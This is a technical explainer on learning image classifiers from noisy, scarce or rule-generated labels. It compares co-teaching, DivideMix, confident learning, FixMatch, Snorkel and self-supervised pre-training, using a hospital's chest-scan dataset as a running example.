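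In pass t through the data, each network selects a fraction 1 − ε · min(t/10, 1) of the batch, where ε is the noise rate. If ε is 20%, the fraction falls from 98% in the first pass to 80% in the tenth and stays there. The developer therefore needs to know the noise rate. Han and colleagues assumed they knew it, and suggest inferring it from a validation set when it is unknown. From its 200 checked scans, the hospital could estimate that its noise rate is between about 15% and 26%.

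A poorly chosen drop rate can greatly reduce accuracy. Han and colleagues changed 45% of the labels in MNIST to the next digit. Accuracy was 66.7% when they dropped 22.5% of each batch, 87.6% at 45%, 97.9% at 56%, and 69.5% at about 68%, so the best drop rate they tried was higher than the noise rate. On CIFAR-10 with the same noise, co-teaching reached 72.6% and ordinary training 49.5%. Forward correction with an estimated T reached only 6.6%, which is worse than guessing, but it beat co-teaching by about two points when the noise was uniform at 20%.

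### DivideMix

Co-teaching throws away the image along with its label. DivideMix discards only the label, which turns the task into semi-supervised learning, meaning learning from labelled and unlabelled examples together. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, also use two networks:

1. Train both networks on all the labels for a few passes (ten for CIFAR-10).
2. Compute each network's loss on every training image and fit two bell curves to the losses. The probability w that an image belongs to the low-loss curve serves as the probability that its label is correct.
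3. Keep the labels for which w is at least 0.5 and remove the others. Each network trains on the division that comes from the other's losses.
4. Replace each kept label y with w·y + (1 − w)·p, where p is the network's own prediction. For images without a label, use the average of both networks' predictions.
5. Sharpen the new labels by moving their probabilities closer to 0 or 1, blend random pairs of images and their labels, and train on the blends.
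6. Go back to step 2 after every pass. The finished classifier averages the predictions of the two networks.

Suppose a scan is labeled "pneumonia", w is 0.6 and the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.3. The new label is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 for pneumonia. Sharpening raises this to 0.87, so the image still counts as pneumonia, but less firmly than with the original label of 1.

DivideMix doesn't need a known noise rate or clean labels to train on, but Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the weight given to unlabelled images. The best weight tended to rise with the noise rate. They also found that class-dependent noise can spoil the division, because the networks fit the wrong labels during the first passes and then have losses near zero on almost everything. They fixed this by penalising confident predictions in those passes. Their loss also pushes the networks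 towards predicting every class equally often. That suits CIFAR-10, where the classes are the same size, but a hospital with few pneumonia cases would have to change that part of the loss.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise, DivideMix reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for ordinary training. With 20% uniform noise, DivideMix reached 96.1% and ordinary training 86.8%. Blending pairs of images, without the rest of DivideMix, peaked at 95.6% in the same setting, so a much simpler method gets most of the benefit when the noise rate is moderate. However, the simpler method's accuracy fell to 92.3% by the end of training, while DivideMix's hardly fell.

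### Confident learning

Confident learning finds the wrong labels first and leaves the choice of training method open. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, proceed as follows:

1. Divide the training set into four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the fourth, then rotate until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
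3. Look for classes whose predicted probability for an example reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. Count the example as a likely member of that class, whatever its label.
4. Rescale the counts to match the number of labels in each class. This gives an estimate of how often each true class carries each label, and therefore of T.
5. Remove the examples whose label and likely class differ, and train a new model on the rest, with extra weight to make up for the missing examples.

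Say the threshold is 85% for "healthy" and 60% for "pneumonia". A scan labelled "healthy" with a predicted 65% chance of pneumonia passes only the pneumonia threshold, so the method flags it. Separate thresholds matter because models are often less confident about some classes than others, particularly rare ones.

The method needs neither clean labels nor a known noise rate. It also produces a list that people can check, so the hospital could send the flagged scans to a doctor instead of deleting them. Northcutt and colleagues used it to find errors in MNIST, and estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", a broader class. They prove that it finds all the wrong labels and no others if, among other conditions, the noise is class-dependent and the errors in the model's predicted probabilities stay within a limit.

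Wrong labels are much harder to detect when they outnumber correct ones. Clothing1M contains a million product photographs in 14 classes, with labels taken from the surrounding text on shopping sites. About 38% of the labels are wrong. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) reports that one class in the part with checked labels has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. Most detection methods did no better on that class than picking at random.

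### Results on human-made noise

The methods differ widely in accuracy when trained on labels from real people. The table shows their accuracy on correctly labelled test images. The figures for generalised cross-entropy come from *ε-Softmax* (2025) and the others from Wei and colleagues. Co-teaching+ is a later version of co-teaching.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, one worker (17% wrong) | CIFAR-10N, hardest version (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) |
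|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| Forward correction | 86.9% | 79.8% | 57.0% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.6% | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| Co-teaching+ | 89.7% | 83.3% | 57.9% |
| DivideMix | 95.2% | 92.6% | 71.1% |

Ordinary training on correct labels reaches 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100N, forward correction and generalised cross-entropy therefore recover less than a tenth of the accuracy lost to noise. Newer losses do better. The one in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reached 62.2%, still well behind DivideMix. Part of DivideMix's lead is unrelated to noise, since it also beats ordinary training on the correct labels of CIFAR-10 by 2.5 points. The figures are somewhat inflated because they are each method's best accuracy during training, and finding that best point requires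 clean test labels.

Progress on artificial noise doesn't always carry over to human errors. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reached 84.3% on Animal-10N, a set of 50,000 animal photographs with about 8% of the labels wrong. Several methods that do well on artificial noise did worse there, which suggests that researchers have tuned some of them to artificial errors. On CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform noise, the new method reached 96.4%, barely more than DivideMix reached in 2020. *Step-E* (2025) uses only human labels in its experiments, on the grounds that random flipping crudely imitates real mistakes. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) tests on human labels and three kinds of artificial noise.

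Results on Clothing1M are weak evidence of how well training from scratch works. *Beyond Loss Values* (2026) describes starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet as standard practice for this dataset. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) used such weights, as did Li and colleagues when DivideMix reached 74.8% accuracy. WebVision, a collection of pictures from web searches, may be a better guide, since neither of the last two papers mentions pre-trained weights for it. On its first 50 classes, DivideMix reached 77.3%, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 65.2%.

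Results on Clothing1M show how much clean labels help. Patrini and colleagues reached 69.8% accuracy with forward correction on the million noisy labels, and 75.2% with ordinary training on 50,000 clean ones. Further training the network from the noisy labels on the clean ones raised its accuracy to 80.4%. Even DivideMix, using only the noisy labels, scored slightly below 75.2%.

Some recent methods therefore require a clean subset. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) sets aside 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to guide training on the rest, and *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) also relies on clean data. The hospital has only 200 checked scans and needs some of them for testing.

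### Errors that follow the content of the input

All these methods fail most seriously when the errors follow something visible in the input, because the network then learns the errors as a rule. Wei and colleagues measured a mild form of this by comparing human labels with artificial ones that had the same transition matrix, so the two differed only in whether the errors depended on the image. On the hardest version of CIFAR-10N, ordinary training was 9 points less accurate with human errors than with artificial ones, and forward correction was 7 points less accurate. DivideMix was only 0.3 points less accurate, and a method called ELR did slightly better with the human errors. On CIFAR-100N, the drop was about a point or less for most methods. Networks also memorised the human errors more easily, which Wei and colleagues attribute to people mislabelling ambiguous images more often.

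DivideMix's good result probably depends on most images of each kind having correct labels. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's scans show a faint, harmless scar, and the software labels 900 of them "pneumonia" because it misreads radiologists' phrase for such scars. A network will soon learn that these scars mean pneumonia, and the 100 correct labels will then have the highest losses. Co-teaching would drop these correct labels, and DivideMix would replace them with "pneumonia". Confident learning would flag them as errors, because the models in its first step learn the same false rule from the other three parts of the data. Generalised cross-entropy would reduce their influence. Forward correction would use an error rate averaged over all healthy scans, perhaps 10%, although the rate for these scans is 90%.

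A better algorithm can't solve this from the scans and labels alone, because the hospital would hold the same files if 900 of the 1,000 patients really did have pneumonia. Someone who alters labels on purpose can choose such errors for this reason. Only outside information, such as a doctor's diagnosis, can distinguish the two cases, and checking a random sample may not provide enough of it. The hospital's 200 checked scans would include about four with the scar, and their wrong labels would be hard to notice among some 40 errors. The hospital would be far more likely to find the problem if it took each common phrase in the radiologists' reports and checked twenty scans whose reports contain it.

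## Training from scratch when labels are few or written as rules

Co-teaching, DivideMix and similar methods start from a large set of doubtful labels. The hospital could instead discard the software's labels and keep the scans, leaving 200 labelled images and 49,800 unlabelled ones. Or its radiologists could write rules of thumb for recognising pneumonia from a patient's records, and a program could apply them to every scan. Both approaches can start from random weights.

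### FixMatch

Semi-supervised methods for images draw on two ideas. In pseudo-labelling, the pseudo-labels come from the same network that trains on them. In consistency training, the network has to give the same answer for differently altered copies of an image, because a photograph of a truck still shows a truck after a small shift. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined the two. Each training step uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones:

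1. Train on the labelled images in the ordinary way, after slightly altering them.
2. Make a weakly altered copy of each unlabelled image, by flipping it left to right half the time and shifting it by up to an eighth of its size.
3. Run the network on the weak copy. If some class gets a probability of at least 95%, that class becomes the image's pseudo-label. Otherwise, ignore the image for this step.
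4. Make a strongly altered copy of the same image, with random distortions and a blanked-out patch.
5. Train the network to predict the pseudo-label from the strong copy.

The loss is

L = (1/B) Σ H(y_b, p(α(x_b))) + λ · (1/μB) Σ 1[max q_b ≥ τ] · H(ŷ_b, p(A(u_b))).

The first sum covers the B = 64 labelled images x_b with their labels y_b, and the second covers the μB = 448 unlabelled images u_b. α is the weak alteration, A is the strong one, p is the network's predicted probabilities and H is the cross-entropy. For each unlabelled image, q_b is the prediction for the weakly altered copy, and ŷ_b is the most probable class in q_b. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the highest probability in q_b reaches the threshold τ = 0.95, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ was 1 in most of the experiments.

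Suppose the network gives the weak copy of a scan a 97% chance of pneumonia and the strong copy only 60%. The scan gets the label "pneumonia" and adds −log 0.6, or about 0.5, to the second sum. If the network had given the weak copy 80%, which is below the threshold, the scan would have added nothing. Few unlabelled images reach the threshold early in training, so the network learns mostly from the labelled images at first and more from the unlabelled ones as its predictions become more confident.

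The two copies need to differ in difficulty. The weak copy is easy, so its label is more likely to be right, and the strong copy is hard enough to teach the network something. When Sohn and colleagues used weak alterations for both, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely better than guessing. When they used strong alterations for both, training broke down early.

In 2020, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40 labels, or four per class. Plain pseudo-labelling reached about 50% with 250 labels. FixMatch's network had only 1.5 million weights, none of them pre-trained. The 40-label result depended heavily on which images were labelled, with a standard deviation of 3.35 points across five selections, compared with 0.33 points for 250 labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FixMatch reached only about 51% with four labels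 per class.

CIFAR-10 is also an easy case for this method. Its classes are the same size, and every unlabelled photograph belongs to one of them. A truck with a blank patch on it is still recognisable, but a blank patch on a chest scan may cover the only sign of pneumonia. The network would then learn to answer "pneumonia" for what looks like a healthy lung, so the hospital would need a radiologist to approve the alterations.

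Researchers have since modified how FixMatch obtains and selects pseudo-labels. Sohn and colleagues themselves tested an add-on called distribution alignment, which pushes the network to predict each class about as often as it occurs among the labelled images. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels to about 60%, but it could do harm if the hospital had deliberately checked more pneumonia cases than a random sample would contain. *CoVar* (2026) selects pseudo-labels by a measure of variance as well as by confidence. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) groups similar images to obtain extra pseudo-labels for the start of training. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) still uses FixMatch itself to label whole collections.

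### How confident mistakes reinforce themselves

FixMatch trains the network on its own confident predictions, some of which are wrong. Suppose the hospital scans its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and most of the labelled pneumonia cases come from that machine. The network may learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. It then gives a portable scan of healthy lungs a 96% chance of pneumonia, which is above the threshold, so FixMatch trains it to label that scan as pneumonia. The next time, the probability is 98%, and similar scans that used to fall just below the threshold now pass it too.

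Researchers call this confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network trained with naive pseudo-labelling overfits its own wrong labels. Blending random pairs of images, as DivideMix also does, and including a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch reduced the problem. In the portable-scanner example, a few labelled portable scans of healthy lungs would help more than either technique, because they are counterexamples to the false rule.

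The problem gets worse as labels get scarcer. According to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples*, much of the overfitting may happen early in training, so the accuracy of the first pseudo-labels matters a great deal. A stricter threshold makes pseudo-labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. In Sohn and colleagues' tests, raising the threshold from 95% to 99% did little harm, while a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) warns that too strict a threshold may select mostly easy examples, from which the network learns little.

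A 95% threshold doesn't guarantee that 95% of the pseudo-labels are right, since networks can be overconfident. Even if it did, 40,000 pseudo-labels could include up to 2,000 errors, concentrated among the kinds of scans that the network tends to misclassify. The hospital may therefore replace its software's patterned errors with the network's own, and anyone who can add images to the unlabelled pool could deliberately encourage such errors.

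### Choosing which examples to label

If the hospital can pay for more expert labels, it can use active learning to choose which scans to label in batches, retraining the network after each batch. The simplest selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the scans with the least certain predictions. A label for a scan with a 52% predicted chance of pneumonia should improve the network more than a label for one with 99%. Other rules pick scans that are typical of many others, or very different from any already labeled, so that the labels cover the range of scans better.

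*Uncertainty Herding* (2024) cites earlier research finding that uncertainty sampling can do worse than random choice when there are few labels, presumably because the network's uncertainty estimates aren't yet reliable. Coverage rules do better at that stage but often fall behind later. How many labels count as few depends on the data and the network, so it is hard to know beforehand. *Uncertainty Herding* therefore proposes a single method that adapts as the number of labels grows.

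FixMatch shows how much the choice of images to label can matter. With one labelled image per class on CIFAR-10, Sohn and colleagues reached a median accuracy of 64% using randomly chosen images, 78% using the most typical images and 10% using the least typical. They identified the typical images with networks trained on all the labels, so a developer with few labels couldn't copy the procedure. Still, the result suggests that a hospital with very few labels would do better to use them on typical scans.

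In practice, the gains over random choice are uneven. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), random choice generally did worse than the best rules on newsgroup posts, and the gap became clearer with more labels. On some image collections, random choice did about as well as the popular rule BADGE once there were many labels. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites one study in which uncertainty sampling did worse than random choice for much of the training and another in which a coverage rule brought no gain. It also notes that the reported accuracy of random choice differs by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings, so some published gains may reflect a weak baseline.

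Scans chosen by active learning also make a poor test set because they aren't typical. If the hospital picks the hardest ones, the classifier will look less accurate than it is. The hospital still needs a separate random sample to measure accuracy, and *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* found that researchers almost never count the cost of labelling such a sample.

### Labels written as rules

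*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a weak supervision system in which experts write short programs called labelling functions. Each function votes for a label on an example or abstains. For the hospital, one function might vote "pneumonia" if the conclusion of the radiologist's report mentions the disease without a "no" before it. Another might check whether a doctor prescribed antibiotics.

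In Snorkel, experts write labelling rules, and the program applies them to every unlabelled example. A statistical model called the label model estimates each rule's accuracy and combines the rules' votes into a probability for each label. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier, the end model, on those probabilities.

The rules and the final model can use different data. For example, a hospital can label old scans by applying rules to their written reports, then train a classifier on the images alone, so that it works on new scans that have no report yet. Ratner and colleagues tried this with 3,851 chest X-rays and 18 rules applied to the reports. The image classifier had a 72.0% chance of ranking a random abnormal scan above a random normal one, compared with 76.2% for a classifier trained on hand labels. Both classifiers started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, so the result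 doesn't show how well the approach works from scratch.

Rules can also save time. In a user study, 14 researchers spent a day learning Snorkel, during which they had two and a half hours to write rules for finding married couples in news articles. Ratner and colleagues compared the resulting models with others trained on seven hours' worth of crowd workers' labels, or about 2,500 labels each. Eight of the 14 researchers produced models that matched or beat those trained on the crowd workers' labels.

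### Inferring accuracy from agreement

The label model can estimate how accurate the rules are without seeing a single correct label. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a particularly simple method. Write +1 for a "pneumonia" vote and −1 for a "no pneumonia" vote, and let Y be the true answer in the same code. The strength of rule i is the average of its vote times Y:

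aᵢ = E[vᵢY] = 2 × accuracy − 1.

A rule that is always right has strength 1, and a coin toss has strength 0. The hospital can't compute aᵢ directly because it doesn't know Y. It can compute the average of vᵢvⱼ, which is +1 when two rules agree and −1 when they disagree. If the rules make their mistakes independently, this average equals the product of their strengths, because Y² is always 1:

E[vᵢvⱼ] = E[vᵢY · vⱼY] = aᵢaⱼ.

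Suppose the hospital has three such rules. Rule 1 reads the report's conclusion, rule 2 looks for antibiotics and rule 3 looks for a fever. For simplicity, assume that half of the scans show pneumonia, that every rule always votes, and that each is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients. The program counts how often each pair agrees:

| Pair of rules | Scans on which they agree | Agreement average |
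|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 1 and 3 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 2 and 3 | 54% | 0.08 |

Multiplying the first two averages gives a₁²a₂a₃, and dividing by the third leaves a₁². The strength of rule 1 is therefore

a₁ = √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8,

which means an accuracy of 90%. Rule 2 then has strength 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4 and accuracy 70%, and rule 3 has strength 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2 and accuracy 60%. Strengths of −0.8, −0.4 and −0.2 would produce the same agreement, so the method also has to assume that the rules are better than chance on average.

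The calculation needs many unlabelled examples if some rules are weak. With 1,000 scans, the average of 0.08 for rules 2 and 3 could easily be between 0.02 and 0.14 instead. At 0.14, the estimate for rule 1 would drop to 80%, and at 0.02, its strength would be 1.6, which is impossible. With 50,000 scans, the same source of error leaves the estimate between about 88% and 92%. When there are more than three rules, Fu and colleagues repeat the calculation for every suitable group of three and take the mean or median. Snorkel uses the same agreements and disagreements but searches for the accuracies that make the whole pattern of votes most probable.

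The hospital can now settle disagreements. Suppose rule 1 votes "no pneumonia" on a scan and the other two vote "pneumonia". If the patient is healthy, rule 1 is right and the others are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If the patient has pneumonia, the probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. Both were equally likely beforehand, so the probability of "no pneumonia" is

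0.108 / (0.108 + 0.042) = 0.72.

A majority vote would have labelled the scan "pneumonia". The end model trains on both answers, weighted 0.72 for "no pneumonia" and 0.28 for "pneumonia", so a doubtful label has less influence than a certain one.

Weighting the votes helps little when most examples get only one vote, because there are no other votes to weigh it against, or when they get very many votes from decent rules, because the majority is then almost always right. Ratner and colleagues found the largest gain, 7 points of label accuracy, on the X-ray reports, which averaged 2.3 votes each. On a chemistry task with 1.2 votes per example, the gain was 0.1 points. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Stronger Than You Think* that a plain majority vote and an older method from 1979 did best among the label models they tested.

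### Rules at Google

In *Snorkel DryBell*, Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) tested weak supervision on classification tasks at Google. One task was to detect content about a particular topic, which made up less than 1% of the test examples. A developer wrote ten rules, and the system used them to label 684,000 examples. A classifier trained on these labels was about as good as one trained on 80,000 hand labels. In a second task, eight rules and 6.5 million unlabelled examples produced a classifier about as good as one trained on 12,000 hand labels. The classifiers were logistic regressions, which are linear like probes, and were trained on features similar to those Google already used in production.

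However, the developers had 11,000 hand-labelled examples for the topic task, which they could consult while writing the rules and adjusting the classifier. Many of the rules also used models and databases that Google had already built. When Bach and colleagues kept only the rules that match patterns in the content, the classifiers' scores fell from 117.5% and 105.2% of those achieved by training directly on the hand-labelled development examples to 86.1% and 62.5%. A hospital doesn't have internal models like Google's, and using someone else's would make its labels depend on a third party again.

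The number of hand labels that a set of rules can replace varies by task. In 2023, Dawei Zhu and colleagues argued that fine-tuning on as few as 50 correct labels often matches weak supervision. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that fewer than 200 labels were enough on four of six older benchmarks, but attributed this to how simple those tasks are. On harder tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 kinds, it took more than 1,000 hand labels to match weak supervision. These comparisons all used pre-trained language models, so they don't show how many labels rules would replace for a developer who starts from random weights.

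### When rules share a mistake

The label model overestimates the accuracy of rules that make the same mistakes, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. For example, a patient with a kidney infection may have a fever and a prescription for antibiotics, and the infection then causes two of the hospital's rules to vote "pneumonia" incorrectly.

Suppose rule 3 were an exact copy of rule 2, with an accuracy of 70%. Their agreement average would be 1, and each would have an average of 0.32 with rule 1. The formula would then give rule 1 a strength of √(0.32 × 0.32 / 1) = 0.32, or an accuracy of 66%, and the two copies an accuracy of 100%. The label model would output the copies' label on every scan and get 30% of the labels wrong, although rule 1 alone would get only 10% wrong. Ratner and colleagues describe a worse case with ten rules. Five are identical and no better than a coin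 toss, and the other five are independent and 99% accurate. A model that assumes independence estimates an accuracy of 100% for the identical rules and 50% for the good ones.

Developers can relax the assumption that rules are independent. Snorkel searches for pairs of rules that agree more often than their estimated accuracies would explain, and corrects for the overlap. When Ratner and colleagues pooled 125 rules from their user study, many of them probably redundant, this correction helped the pooled label model beat the best individual participant's by more than six points. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) notes that some label models still assume independence, while others account for the connections between rules.

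These corrections don't help if all the rules misread the same phrase in the radiologists' reports, because the votes will show no sign of the error. Rules based on different evidence, such as lab results, make this shared error less likely.

Developers with some correct labels can measure each rule's accuracy directly instead of inferring it. Vasudevan (2025), in *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems*, did this for LinkedIn's job search, using 4,500 search results labelled by staff to set the weights of ten rules. The rules then corrected the labels of a training set with hundreds of millions of examples. After the new ranking model launched, positive ratings from recruiters rose by 11% and the number of job-search sessions rose by 0.8%. By Vasudevan's formula, the hospital could use its 200 checked scans to estimate each rule's accuracy to within about seven percentage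 points at worst. That's enough to detect a rule that is no better than chance, but not one that fails only on a rare kind of scan.

Rules are easier to repair than networks because anyone who can read the code can see why a rule voted as it did. Once a doctor spots the misread phrase, a programmer can fix the rule and relabel all 50,000 scans the same day. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) partly automates such repairs, using a small set of examples with known labels. Rules can also help find errors in existing labels. *SALUS* (2026) combines rules through a label model to find wrong answers in benchmarks for programs that turn questions into database queries. The hospital could treat its software's label as one more vote and send a doctor the scans where the other rules outweigh it.

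## Learning features from unlabelled or generated data

FixMatch has to learn what chests look like and what pneumonia looks like at the same time. The hospital could separate these tasks by training an encoder on its 50,000 scans without labels, then fitting a linear probe on the checked scans. This is in-domain pre-training, meaning self-supervised learning on the developer's own data. It needs no outside weights, and the software's wrong labels can't damage the encoder because the encoder's training doesn't use them.

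Many methods make two altered copies of each image and train the encoder to give both copies similar features. The encoder could do this by giving every image the same features, but those features would be useless. Researchers call this collapse, and the methods differ mainly in how they prevent it.

### SimCLR

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, which prevents collapse by comparing each image with the others in its batch:

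1. Take a batch of N images and make two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring.
2. Run all 2N copies through the encoder to get their features.
3. Run the features through a small extra network, the projection head, which reduces them to 128 numbers.
4. For each copy, measure how well these numbers pick out its partner from the other 2N − 1 copies.
5. Adjust the weights of both networks to make the partners easier to pick out.

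After training, the developer throws away the projection head and keeps the encoder. The loss for copy i, whose partner is copy j, is

ℓ = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ].

The similarity s is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

For example, a batch might contain two scans, A and B, with τ = 0.5. If one copy of A has a similarity of 0.9 to the other copy of A, and of 0.1 and −0.1 to the two copies of B, dividing by 0.5 and taking exponentials gives 6.05, 1.22 and 0.82. The loss is then −log(6.05/8.09), or 0.29. With a collapsed encoder, all three similarities would be 1, and the loss would be −log(1/3), or 1.10. If the batch had 4,096 images, the collapsed encoder's loss would be 9.0.

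Bigger batches make the partner harder to find, and Chen and colleagues used up to 8,192 images per batch. The loss also treats every other image as different, so if most of the hospital's patients are healthy, most comparisons will push apart scans that the final classifier should give the same label.

### Barlow Twins

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compare features with each other instead of comparing images. They also make two copies of every image and use a projection head, but theirs has 8,192 outputs. For each pair of outputs i and j, the program calculates Cᵢⱼ, the correlation across the batch between output i on the first copies and output j on the second copies. The loss is

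L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ².

The first term is zero if each output rises and falls in the same way on both sets of copies. An output with the same value for every scan can't do this, which rules out complete collapse. But all 8,192 outputs could still give the same useful number, so the second term penalises duplication. Its weight λ is only 0.005, but there are 67 million pairs of different outputs. If all the outputs were identical, the second term would be about 335,000, while the first term is only 8,192 when none of the outputs are correlated across the two sets.

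Zbontar and colleagues tested each term alone by fitting linear probes on ImageNet. Accuracy was 71.4% with both terms, 57.3% with only the first and 0.1% with only the second, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Barlow Twins did almost as well with batches of 256 images as with larger ones, whereas SimCLR lost about 4 points at that size.

The features are most useful when labels are scarce. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, or about 13 per class, a network trained only on the labelled images reached 25.4% accuracy. Fine-tuning a SimCLR encoder on the same labelled images reached 48.3%, and fine-tuning a Barlow Twins encoder reached 55.0%. Both encoders were first trained on all of ImageNet's images without labels, so the comparison resembles the hospital's situation, although the hospital has far fewer images.

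### Masked prediction and JEPA

Masked prediction, in which the network fills in hidden parts of a scan, needs no extra protection against collapse, because a collapsed encoder would produce the same picture for every patient and get most of them wrong. Its weakness is that it scores every pixel, so ribs and bed rails count for much more than a faint shadow covering 1% of the scan. The network can miss the shadow and still have a low error.

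A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the features of one view of an image from another view and ignores the pixels. Collapse then becomes possible again, because identical features are easy to predict. Earlier methods prevented it with a combination of tricks, such as a second "teacher" network whose weights slowly follow those of the first. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replace these tricks with a regulariser, an explicit penalty on unwanted features. It works as follows:

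1. Choose about 1,000 random directions in feature space.
2. Project the features of every image in the batch onto each direction, which gives one number per image and direction.
3. For each direction, measure how far the distribution of these numbers is from a standard bell curve.
4. Average the results and add them to the loss.

The full loss is

L = (1 − λ) · L_pred + λ · L_bell,

where L_pred is the average squared distance between the features of each view and the mean features of the large views of the same image. L_bell is the result of step 4, and λ is usually 0.05. In a collapsed encoder, the numbers along every direction would form a single spike, which is far from a bell curve. Balestriero and LeCun chose a bell curve with equal spread in every direction because they prove, under certain assumptions, that it minimises the worst-case error when nobody knows which task the features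 will serve.

LeJEPA's loss also predicts well how useful the encoder will be. Across many training runs, the rank correlation between the loss and the accuracy of a linear probe was about 85%, and nearly 99% after a correction for the choice of λ. The hospital could therefore compare several encoders by their losses and keep its 200 labels for the probe and the final test. The method also worked on small collections, including about 1,000 pictures of flowers and 11,000 galaxy images. On the galaxy images, it beat encoders pre-trained on general photographs.

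However, the penalty applies to the output of the projection head, which the developer later discards. Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026) found in *λ-JEPA* that the encoder can stay partly collapsed even when that output shows no sign of collapse. In their example, an encoder produces two features, X and 0, where X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The projection head turns them into X and |X|, which both vary and are uncorrelated, although the encoder provides only one useful number.

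Demirel and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the encoder's own features. For a direction in which the features have variance s, it is

½ (s − log s − 1),

plus a term that keeps the average near zero. The penalty is zero at s = 1, about 1.8 at s = 0.01, and grows without limit as s approaches zero. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet after 100 passes over the images. DINO and iBOT are older methods with a teacher network.

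| Method | Small vision transformer | Larger vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 62.5% | 69.7% |
| λ-JEPA | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| DINO | 70.0% | 73.9% |
| iBOT | 70.9% | 77.0% |

LeJEPA's simplicity thus comes with considerably lower accuracy on ImageNet. LeJEPA may still suit a hospital that lacks the resources for a method that needs more careful tuning, particularly since tuning normally requires labels.

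### Choosing the alterations

These methods need no labels, but the choice of alterations still reflects human judgement about what matters in an image. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour and learn little else. When they raised the colour distortion from an eighth of its usual strength to full strength, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change reduced the accuracy of ordinary training with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%, so experience with supervised training is a poor guide to choosing alterations for these methods. Barlow Twins also lost accuracy when Zbontar and colleagues removed some alterations.

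As with FixMatch, alterations that suit photographs may be wrong for chest scans, so a radiologist should approve them. Pneumonia often affects only one lung. If one crop shows the sick lung and the other shows the healthy one, training pushes the encoder to give them the same features and so ignore the disease. Crops of the same X-ray also share the brightness and contrast produced by the machine, which the encoder can use as a shortcut, just as it can use colour. Random changes in contrast would remove the shortcut, but strong ones could also hide a faint shadow.

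### Images made from formulas

Developers can also pre-train on images that a program draws. Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, used fractals, patterns whose parts resemble the whole. A program can draw one by repeatedly shrinking, turning and shifting a point according to a few fixed rules and marking every position it reaches. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) defines the training data as

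x = F(θ, s), y = θ.

The formula F draws image x from the parameters θ and a random seed s. The label y records which parameters the program used, so no one has to label the images by hand and the labels are always correct. For example, the program might choose 1,000 sets of parameters and draw many different images from each. The network then learns to tell which set produced an image.

Recognising fractals has no use in itself, but it seems to teach a network to detect shapes. *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Formula-driven Supervised Learning* (2022) found that simple combinations of object outlines worked as well as fractals, and that harder pre-training tasks generally gave better results. *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Very Limited Synthesized Images* (Nakamura, Kataoka and colleagues, 2023) used only one fractal for each of 21,000 classes and matched or beat pre-training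 on 14 million photographs.

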